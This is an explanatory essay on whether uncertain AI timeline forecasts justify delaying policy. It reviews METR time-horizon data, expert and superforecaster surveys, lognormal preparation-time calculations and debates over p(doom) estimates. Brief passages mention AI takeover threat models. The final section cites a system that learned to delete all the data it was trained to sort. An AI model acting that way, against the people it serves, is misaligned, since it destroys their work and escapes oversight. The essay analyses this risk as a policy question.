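# Forecast uncertainty as a reason for not acting on advanced AI

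## The argument for waiting and the forecasts behind it

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match or surpass people at most kinds of work differ by decades. Some people conclude that governments should delay new measures on advanced AI until the dates are clearer. Their opponents reply that by then it may be too late to prepare. People made similar arguments in political debates over tobacco and climate change. In the AI debate, the uncertainty is mostly in timeline forecasts.

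### How a timeline forecast works

A forecast of this kind starts with an event, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do, so the forecaster needs to define what would count. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The forecast range is the span of dates that gets most of the probability. Many forecasts also depend on a condition, such as "if nobody deliberately slows development", and a reader who misses it will misread the date.

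The year people remember from a forecast may not be its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AGI arrives in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come well before the median if the remaining probability is spread over many later years. For example, a forecaster who gives 20 percent to 2027 and 4 percent to each of the next twenty years reaches even odds only in 2035.

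### How far apart the forecasts are

The later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record at predicting world events) in April and May. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a system on commercial sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Panelists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, not when it would first exist.

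The median expert expected AGI by 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Both forecasts assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80 percent gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, though this is rough because the two medians come from separate answers. The chance then reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s, several years later than the experts' median date of 2050.

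The early dates come largely from people reacting to one document. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI is speeding up research and development at one of the leading AI companies. Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts sharply. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent.

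All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody slows development substantially. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one of them. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median for superintelligence, AI that outdoes people at nearly everything, "perhaps" in early 2028, again assuming no slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought these revisions were in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting.

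| Forecaster | Event | Date or odds |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as agreed by most of the panel | 2050 (middle half of the probability: 2039–2065), if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Perhaps early 2028, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
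| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Outsiders can check little of what prompted the November revisions. Anthropic, which had the right to redact METR's assessment, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues' various methods give similar dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028, but the earliest comes from a model they had filtered to match METR's estimate.

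### How much of the gap is definition

Much of the gap between the forecasts arises because they are about different events, as the institute's own panel shows. Its members also forecast when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, about twenty years earlier than the same panel's dates for the institute's AGI. Eight-hour software tasks are far easier than the work of a superhuman researcher. But the arrival of a superhuman researcher is still a narrower event than the institute's AGI, because it concerns one occupation, can happen inside one company, and doesn't require a product on sale. A person could consistently expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 and the institute's AGI in the 2040s.

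Differences in definition don't explain the whole gap, though. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They describe such AI as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher standard of ability than the institute's 90th-percentile professional. Yet the panel's numbers imply about a 20 percent chance of reaching the institute's lower standard by 2039. The institute's conditions on price, sale and general agreement might account for a few years of the difference. Timing may account for some more, because the panel answered six months before METR's assessment. The rest is a real disagreement about whether AI that automates AI research would then speed up everything else.

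The wording of the forecast event matters even more to officials than to forecasters, because a policy is designed for a particular capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a risk or a policy need changes in kind. Mowshowitz lists six things that people mean by "timelines", including the first system with a given ability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could happen years apart, so a government that needs to know when the first dangerous system will arrive may get a forecast of a different event.

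Forecasters also revise their dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a 2026 comparison of repeated forecasts by the same people, shows that three AI Futures researchers pushed their dates later during 2025, and that two of the three brought them forward again in 2026. Recent errors have mostly been in one direction, however. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that almost everyone expected slower progress over the past 18 months than occurred.

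### The measured trend, and what it does not date

Even well-informed forecasts are opinions. The main measurement behind many of them is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the time a task takes people to the agent's chance of success. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes people, not how long an AI system can run unattended.

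Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR on 20 November 2026 (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new set because its older tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

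The growth rate of this trend is more certain than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworks the human timings and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling that shifts any date by little more than four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so the climb from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the climb from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Leading models passed the easier stretch some time ago, so this weakens the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

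The larger difficulty is that nobody knows what horizon a given threshold requires. If automating AI research took a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, extending the November trend from 27 hours would give a date of roughly September 2027. A working year, 2,000 hours, would give about October 2028, and ten working years would give autumn 2029. A more than hundredfold disagreement about the target therefore moves the date by only about two years, as long as the trend holds and some finite target exists. However, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to the full automation of coding, let alone of research.

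METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, they have clear instructions, and a program can score them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, a less tidy task, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so judgment is improving too, though METR expects the pace to remain hard to establish. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee.

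The most sceptical figures come from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap were constant, a factor of 33 would mean that real work lags the benchmark trend by about a year and a half, which would hardly matter to someone who expects superintelligence in 2028. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so the delay is not fixed. METR's trend therefore gives dates for longer software tasks with checkable answers, but not for AGI, superintelligence or any harm.

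### Four uncertainties that people run together

Someone who says that nobody knows where AI is going may be unsure whether AI will reach a given threshold, when it will do so, how harmful that would be, or which measure would help. Evidence on one of these questions can leave the others just as uncertain.

Even people who expect fast progress treat whether a development will happen and when it will happen as separate questions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) drew a strong conclusion from METR's assessment that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He drew only a moderate conclusion about whether progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still hold it back. The institute's panel gave a median date of 2050, but also a 20 percent chance that the event will not happen this century.

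Whether AGI is forecast to arrive soon or much later does not show whether it will be harmful. In the panel that gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expect AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

People who agree on the date and the danger can also disagree on the remedy, and a more precise date would not settle which of them is right. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Jurkovic gives similar dates and also wants a pause, but would focus on persuading the companies directly or on Californian law, and would turn to the federal government only after a major incident.

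### The argument in four premises

At full strength, the argument for waiting runs as follows.

1. The date at which AI will reach dangerous or transformative abilities is too uncertain to act on.
2. Better information will come, and it will come in time for governments to use it.
3. Acting now costs more than acting later, or is harder to undo.
4. Those who want action carry the burden of proof: they must show their case before policy changes.

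The argument concludes that governments should wait, and each of its premises has some merit. A finance ministry can't plan much around an expert forecast whose middle 50% of probability spans 26 years. New information does keep arriving, and forecasters revised their dates within days of METR's assessment. Early rules can also target the wrong thing. If a law at the start of 2026 had imposed duties on any model with a 20-hour horizon on METR's tasks, it would have relied on a measurement those tasks could not reliably provide, and a legislature might have needed years to fix it. People who want the state to restrict what others build also ordinarily bear the burden of justifying it.

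Uncertainty about the date does not by itself favour delay, since the event may come early as easily as late. It becomes a reason to wait when combined with the second and third premises, that delay will bring knowledge and that little will be lost by it. The burden of proof then settles the cases where it is unclear whether the knowledge gained would outweigh the loss, which on this subject may be most of them. A defender of waiting who establishes that premise hardly needs to establish the other three, because it is enough that the other side has failed to refute them.

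The first two premises also conflict somewhat. The more widely forecasts swing, the less reason there is to trust today's dates, but also the less reason to expect next year's to be reliable. A defender can fairly answer that measurements may improve even while forecasts stay poor. But this helps only if the measurements reach the people who decide, and most of the evidence that METR found most informative in November did not reach the public.

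### Inaction, and two other reasons for it

Inaction here means putting off a specific measure that a government could take now, even if nobody calls the delay a decision. A ministry that "continues to monitor" AI instead of requiring companies to report serious incidents is inactive on incident reporting, even if it is busy with other work. A parliament that votes down a licensing scheme because it thinks licensing is harmful is not inactive in this sense, because it has rejected the scheme rather than delayed it. The term is not a criticism, since putting a measure off is sometimes right.

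Two other arguments often lead to the same conclusion. One is that a measure costs more than it is worth, and the other is that restraint at home would give China the lead. If everyone knew for certain that superintelligence would arrive in March 2028, the argument for waiting would fail, because it depends on the date being uncertain. But someone could still think a licensing scheme wasteful, and someone who fears losing a race to China might fear it more. Cost is also part of the argument for waiting, but there the comparison is between acting now and acting later, rather than between acting and never acting.

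The same speaker may use all three, and answering one can leave the others unanswered. Concern about China does not always support inaction. Lifland and colleagues expect that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and they list this among the implications of their forecast, alongside the call for a pause.

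## What a wide range of dates implies for action

The first premise of the argument for waiting is that the date is too uncertain to act on. Whether that is a reason to wait depends on preparation time, the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it work in practice. A government that wants inspectors to check AI developers has to pass a law, find the money and train the staff. If this takes four years, it has to decide four years before it needs the inspectors. The case for waiting therefore depends on how likely the danger is to arrive before the inspectors are ready.

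### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster puts the median arrival of some dangerous ability ten years away, and a safeguard against it takes four years to prepare. A government that starts today will be late only if the ability arrives within four years. The chance of that depends on how widely the forecaster spreads the probability around the median.

A lognormal distribution is a convenient way to describe the spread. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so with a median of ten years, arrival within five years is as likely as arrival after twenty. The distribution has a long tail of late dates, as most published forecasts do. A single parameter sets its width. At 0.3, 80 percent of the probability falls between 7 and 15 years away. At 0.8 that range widens to 4 to 28 years, and at 1.2 to 2 to 47 years.

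With the median fixed at ten years, the chance that the ability arrives before the safeguard is ready rises from about 0.1 percent at a spread of 0.3 to 13 percent at 0.8 and 22 percent at 1.2. Leaving the safeguard for later is therefore safe for a minister who is nearly sure of the ten-year date, but not for one who has very little idea of the date.

For a preparation time p, a median m and a spread parameter s, the formula is:

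P(late) = Φ( ln(p / m) / s )

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If preparation takes less time than the median wait, the logarithm is negative, and a larger s brings the value inside Φ closer to zero, where Φ equals one half. More uncertainty therefore moves the chance of being late towards 50 percent, raising it if preparation is shorter than the median wait and lowering it if preparation is longer.

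| Spread | Middle 80% of dates | Late with a 4-year safeguard | Same, started 2 years later | Late with a 14-year safeguard | Same, started 2 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7–15 years | 0.1% | 4% | 87% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 4–28 years | 13% | 26% | 66% | 72% |
| 1.2 | 2–47 years | 22% | 34% | 61% | 65% |

A government considering waiting should compare starting now with starting later. For the four-year safeguard, a two-year delay adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of being late at the narrowest spread, 14 points at the middle one and 11 at the widest. Delay therefore adds much more risk when the date is uncertain than when it is nearly known. The increase is smaller at the widest spread than at the middle one because more of the probability falls on dates too early for either start. Whether two years of learning would justify the added risk is a separate question.

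### Where the result reverses

Some safeguards, such as a treaty with working inspections, take much longer. If one takes fourteen years and the median forecast for advanced AI is ten, the safeguard will probably be late. In this case, widening the spread lowers the chance of being late, from about 87 percent to 66 and then 61, because AI becomes more likely to arrive after the safeguard is ready.

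Uncertainty is reassuring in this case, but it is still a poor reason to delay the project. At the narrowest spread the project has a 13 percent chance of being ready in time, and a government might reasonably give up on it. At the widest the chance is 39 percent, three times as high. A two-year delay matters less as the spread widens, but it still lowers the chance at every spread, by 7, 6 and then 4 percentage points.

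The chance of being late also doesn't show how late the safeguard will be. For the fourteen-year project, the government is late less often at the widest spread than at the narrowest, but when it is late, the gap averages 8 years instead of 4.4. If a safeguard that is ready in time counts as a gap of zero, the average gap grows from 3.9 years to 4.9. The wider spread is therefore worse even for this project if harm builds up for as long as the safeguard is missing, as it might with AI-assisted fraud. It is still better if one unprotected moment is enough to do all the damage, because then only the chance of being late matters.

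All of these figures assume a median of ten years, but people who disagree about AI usually disagree about the median too. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median of 2050. A lognormal curve fitted to their dates gives only a one or two percent chance of AGI, by the institute's demanding definition, within four years. Someone who accepts those dates can think the range is very wide and still see little hurry about a four-year safeguard against that kind of AGI. But their reason is then a forecast that AGI is probably far off, and they can't rely on that forecast while also saying that forecasts are too uncertain to use.

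### When more uncertainty means more damage

A similar result applies to how bad a harm will be, rather than when it will come. In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) studied climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. They drew 10,000 values from a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3°C, then raised its standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5 degrees without changing the mean. The chance of more than 5 degrees of warming rose from 0.06 percent to 14.5 percent, but the chance of less than 2 degrees, a level many people treat as safe, also rose, from about 1 percent to 42.5 percent.

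Good surprises became more likely along with bad ones, so we can't tell from the spread alone whether to worry more. That depends on how damage grows with warming. Across economic models, this relationship is convex, meaning that each extra degree does more damage than the one before.

If damage equals the square of the warming, a certain three degrees does 9 units of damage. Even odds of two or four degrees means either 4 units or 16, an average of 10, because the hotter case adds 7 units while the cooler one saves only 5. More generally, by Jensen's inequality, the average of d(T) is greater than d at the average T whenever d is strictly convex and T is uncertain. With squared damage, the average is the mean squared plus the variance. For a mean of three degrees, that gives 9.25 units when the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees and 15.25 when it is 2.5. The simulation by Lewandowsky and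 colleagues produced 9.27 and 14.83.

The result assumes that damage is convex over the range that matters. If damage levelled off at high temperatures, more uncertainty could lower the expected total. The result also assumes that the mean stays the same. A lower mean could cancel the effect of a wider spread, but it doesn't have to. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty*, found that lowering only the bottom of the range may well be bad news under reasonable assumptions, because it widens the uncertainty.

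The inequality holds for symmetrical distributions as well as those with a long upper tail. According to Lewandowsky and colleagues, the effect also remains when future costs are discounted, because high sensitivity makes warming faster and so brings the larger damages sooner. The result shows that unchecked emissions are worse when sensitivity is less certain, but it doesn't show how much a country should spend on cutting them.

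Their argument is weaker when they extend it to disagreement among experts. They keep the average probability of crossing a temperature threshold at 20 percent and spread the experts' individual estimates further apart. This makes both very high and very low estimates more common, so anyone who averages the experts still gets 20 percent.

The sea-level example holds even without convex damage. If engineers expect a rise of half a metre, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, they have to raise the defences by about a metre to keep the flood risk unchanged.

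Part of this applies to AI. The gap in the fourteen-year example behaves like convex damage, because an earlier arrival lengthens the gap year for year, while a later one can't shorten it below zero. The result is harder to apply to AI's overall effects, because there is no agreed damage function and a wider range of outcomes includes larger benefits as well as larger harms.

### Planning for early and late dates

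Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, thinks people should plan for both early and late dates rather than choose between them. In *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), he argues that the experts who disagree come from different fields and that nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence, so a narrow forecast requires too much confidence that most of them are wrong. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, with 80 percent of the probability between 3 and 100 years away. He gives it a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

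*Broad Timelines* describes two common policy mistakes. One is to assume whichever date in the range is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. The other is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved, which he thinks is very unlikely to happen before AI is already transforming the world.

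Some psychological evidence suggests that a wide range encourages the first mistake. *Uncertainty as knowledge* (Lewandowsky, Ballard and Pancost, 2015) cites research in which people who wanted a particular outcome saw more variance in the probabilities they were given, and this bias was stronger when the range was wider.

Ord wants governments to give early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI arrives early. But he also thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take years to pay off. If a project takes five years and there is a one in five chance that AI arrives before it is finished, the project keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he allows that the loss might be as much as half, but a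 project with ten times the impact of the quick alternative would easily make up for that. He also returns there to his volcano example, in which a town that may have only a year needs an evacuation plan. If the town does nothing else and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have spent building earthworks to divert the lava.

One reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts the wide range but says that most people should still concentrate on early dates, because early arrival is riskier and, with less changed by then, easier to plan for. Work aimed at early dates also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, which is less true the other way round. The argument seems right for some safeguards. An incident reporting system that a government builds in a hurry for 2028 will still work in 2038. But it is less convincing for an inspection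 treaty, which a series of two-year projects would probably never produce.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, finds that the best dates to prepare for depend on who is acting. Researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably do the most to prevent an AI takeover if they focus on early dates. Funders may do more by preparing for dates around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Governments have large budgets and slow procedures, so in this respect they are more like the funders. Forethought also warns that some of the preparation for late dates has to start now.

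### Measures that do not depend on the date

Some measures are worth taking whether a capability threshold is two years away or twenty, usually because they help with the AI that already exists. The best evidence for this is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which records an agreement between people who had published widely read, opposing accounts of AI's long-run future. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. At the time, their three co-authors from *AI 2027* had median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can.

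In the Asterisk magazine essay, all five want developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and after training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers, and technical expertise inside government. None would let current AI systems control critical infrastructure autonomously.

These are mostly ways of finding out what companies are doing, and the agreement doesn't extend to every kind of preparation. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against a position it attributes to Kapoor and Narayanan, that nobody should prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. The case for a costly measure that is useful only against superintelligence, such as a long halt to training, still depends heavily on when superintelligence would arrive.

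*AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, applies the same idea to a much larger programme. Its evaluators started with more than forty policies and kept twenty that they judged would do well in all five of CFG's scenarios, which range from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own development. One policy is to hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay. Another is to build a high-security data centre, which takes years, so work has to start before anyone knows whether Europe will need it.

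Calling a measure robust settles little about whether to adopt it, since a policy can be useful at any date and still require more money or effort than it is worth. In the list, for example, CFG rates a unified European capital market as very urgent, but also as very difficult and politically unlikely, and describes it as less urgent if progress slows. The twenty choices also depend on the evaluators' own judgment of how each policy would perform.

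### Uncertainty about the remedy

A government may also be unsure whether a measure works, which is a better reason for caution than an uncertain date. The economist William Brainard made the classic argument for this in 1967. A Banque de France article introduces his argument with a comparison Jerome Powell made as chair of the US Federal Reserve, that someone unsure how strong a medicine is should start with a "somewhat smaller dose".

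In Brainard's model, a policymaker tries to minimize the expected squared distance from a target. If a unit of policy has an average effect b with a standard deviation v, and that effect is unrelated to other shocks, the best amount of policy is b²/(b² + v²) times the amount that would be right if the effect were certain. That is 80 percent of the full amount when v is half of b, and 50 percent when they are equal. Uncertainty about the gap between the target and where things are heading doesn't change the best amount, as long as the average gap stays the same. So in this model, uncertainty about the policy's effect is a reason to do less, but uncertainty about the forecast alone is not.

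Even then, it recommends a smaller measure rather than none, as long as the measure helps on average. If a safety rule is as likely to make AI more dangerous as safer, a wide range of dates does not help justify it. For a measure that either works or does nothing, the expected benefit is roughly the chance that it works, times the chance that it is ready in time, times the harm it would prevent. An untested safeguard with a 50% chance of working is therefore worth half as much as a proven one, which may still be more than it costs.

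A government can often respond to both uncertainties by starting early and on a small scale, for example by auditing a few developers before it audits all of them. This works only if part of a measure delivers part of the benefit. CFG says this isn't true of its own programme, and warns that carrying out only some of the twenty policies could leave Europe with fragments that can't compete with its rivals. If CFG is right, a government that doubts the programme will work can't follow Brainard by doing less of it, and has to decide whether to take on the whole programme.

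## Whether such unreliable probabilities should guide policy at all

A government needs someone's probability estimates to work out whether a safeguard will be ready in time, and it may have no good reason to trust them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Their subject was estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, often called p(doom). They don't object to people making such estimates or companies relying on them, but they think governments should not base policy on them.

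### The argument of 2024

An insurer can defend a driver's premium with records of many similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no useful one for extinction by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

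A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Progress in AI depends on research and politics as well as physics, and nobody has a comparable model of it.

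That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent, and the lowest quarter gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a high expert estimate (the 75th percentile) is at least 100 times a low superforecaster estimate (the 25th). The two medians differ only by a factor of eight, but few participants changed their minds, even with money on offer for persuading others.

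A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still earn trust with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Their rules give different probabilities for only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point, so luck affects their scores far more than the difference in rules does.

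Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that F outscores G under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take around a trillion.

These numbers are so large because F and G are forecasting different events. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical wherever their forecasts agree, so most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 events are enough under either score. A simpler check needs only a few hundred. If G gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events and those figures are right, there is only a 5 percent chance that none of the events happens. It is therefore possible in principle to detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. In practice, few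 people have answered 300 suitable questions, and skill at forecasting rare floods or coups may not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. This may be because worried people seek out the subject, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion, or because people learn good reasons to worry by studying it.

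Their other reason is that the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, which pushes unsure forecasters towards higher estimates. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million scores best by reporting the average, about 0.5 percent. But the average is also the right figure for calculating expected harm, so a government has little reason to correct for this as a bias.

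### The premise about legitimacy

So far the argument counts equally against low and high estimates. It becomes an argument against restrictions when combined with a premise about legitimacy, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of contested beliefs they can reasonably reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, disadvantages the people and companies that benefit from open release, and owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that whoever wants the restriction has to justify the probability behind it. The legitimacy premise therefore supports the fourth premise of the argument for waiting, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

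The law professor Matthew Tokson objects in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024) that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He notes that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, though he accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of these.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since described the premise more as a matter of degree. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they call a measure more "extraordinary" if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this standard, an emergency order blocking a model's release needs far better evidence than an ordinary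 law requiring companies to report incidents. This version is easier to defend than the original. It also allows some action on disputed probabilities, so the question becomes how much evidence each kind of law should require.

### Extinction probabilities and capability dates

Narayanan and Kapoor treat forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and when, as a separate matter. Anyone can score such a forecast within a few years, and the two accept that a forecaster with a good record on past milestones deserves some trust about later ones.

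The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been resolved. Four of those concerned AI's performance on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI achieved, and experts in the field had assigned 24.6 percent. The same participants expected green technology to advance faster than it did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general.

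Other tests found errors in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

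People could see that these forecasts were poor and in which direction they erred, so a government could adjust for the error. It could also replace the forecasters with a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, which individual participants in the tournament failed to beat. Nobody can correct a probability of extinction in a similar way.

Even a forecast that anyone can score may be of little use for policy. At the time of the 2024 essay, the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought the question too narrow to mean much, because it defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Events since then partly support them. Todd notes that most forecasters who underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks were right that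 it would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so accuracy hasn't helped settle the disagreement about extinction. This finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor, although 38 questions is a small sample and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed very little. It doesn't support using their essay to dismiss forecasts of capabilities, which they never claimed were useless.

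### What rough numbers are good for

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends stating probabilities even for events without a clear reference class. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argues that the alternative is vague words like "negligible", which people understand very differently. Hickman adds that numbers help two people say what would change their minds. In Hickman's example, one person puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. Both consider how they would respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had expected such an attack and would barely change their estimate.

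The first person's numbers don't fit together. Someone who gives the attack a 1 percent chance and extinction one in a million can't consistently put extinction above one in ten thousand after the attack, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in a hundred thousand. The error supports Hickman's view, since nobody could have spotted it if the example had used only words. But consistent numbers can still be wrong. Hickman also shows that the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. That supports using forecasts for wars, which have happened many times before.

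Tokson thinks forecasters can estimate the risk of extinction by splitting it into parts: whether anyone builds superintelligent AI, whether its goals conflict with ours, and whether it then wipes us out. Each part has some precedent. For instance, AI already beats people at many narrow tasks, and one system trained to sort data learned to delete all of it. He then multiplies the probabilities of the parts together. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but the answer is still imprecise. If each probability could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, the product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 12.5 percent, about as wide as the range Narayanan and Kapoor complained about.

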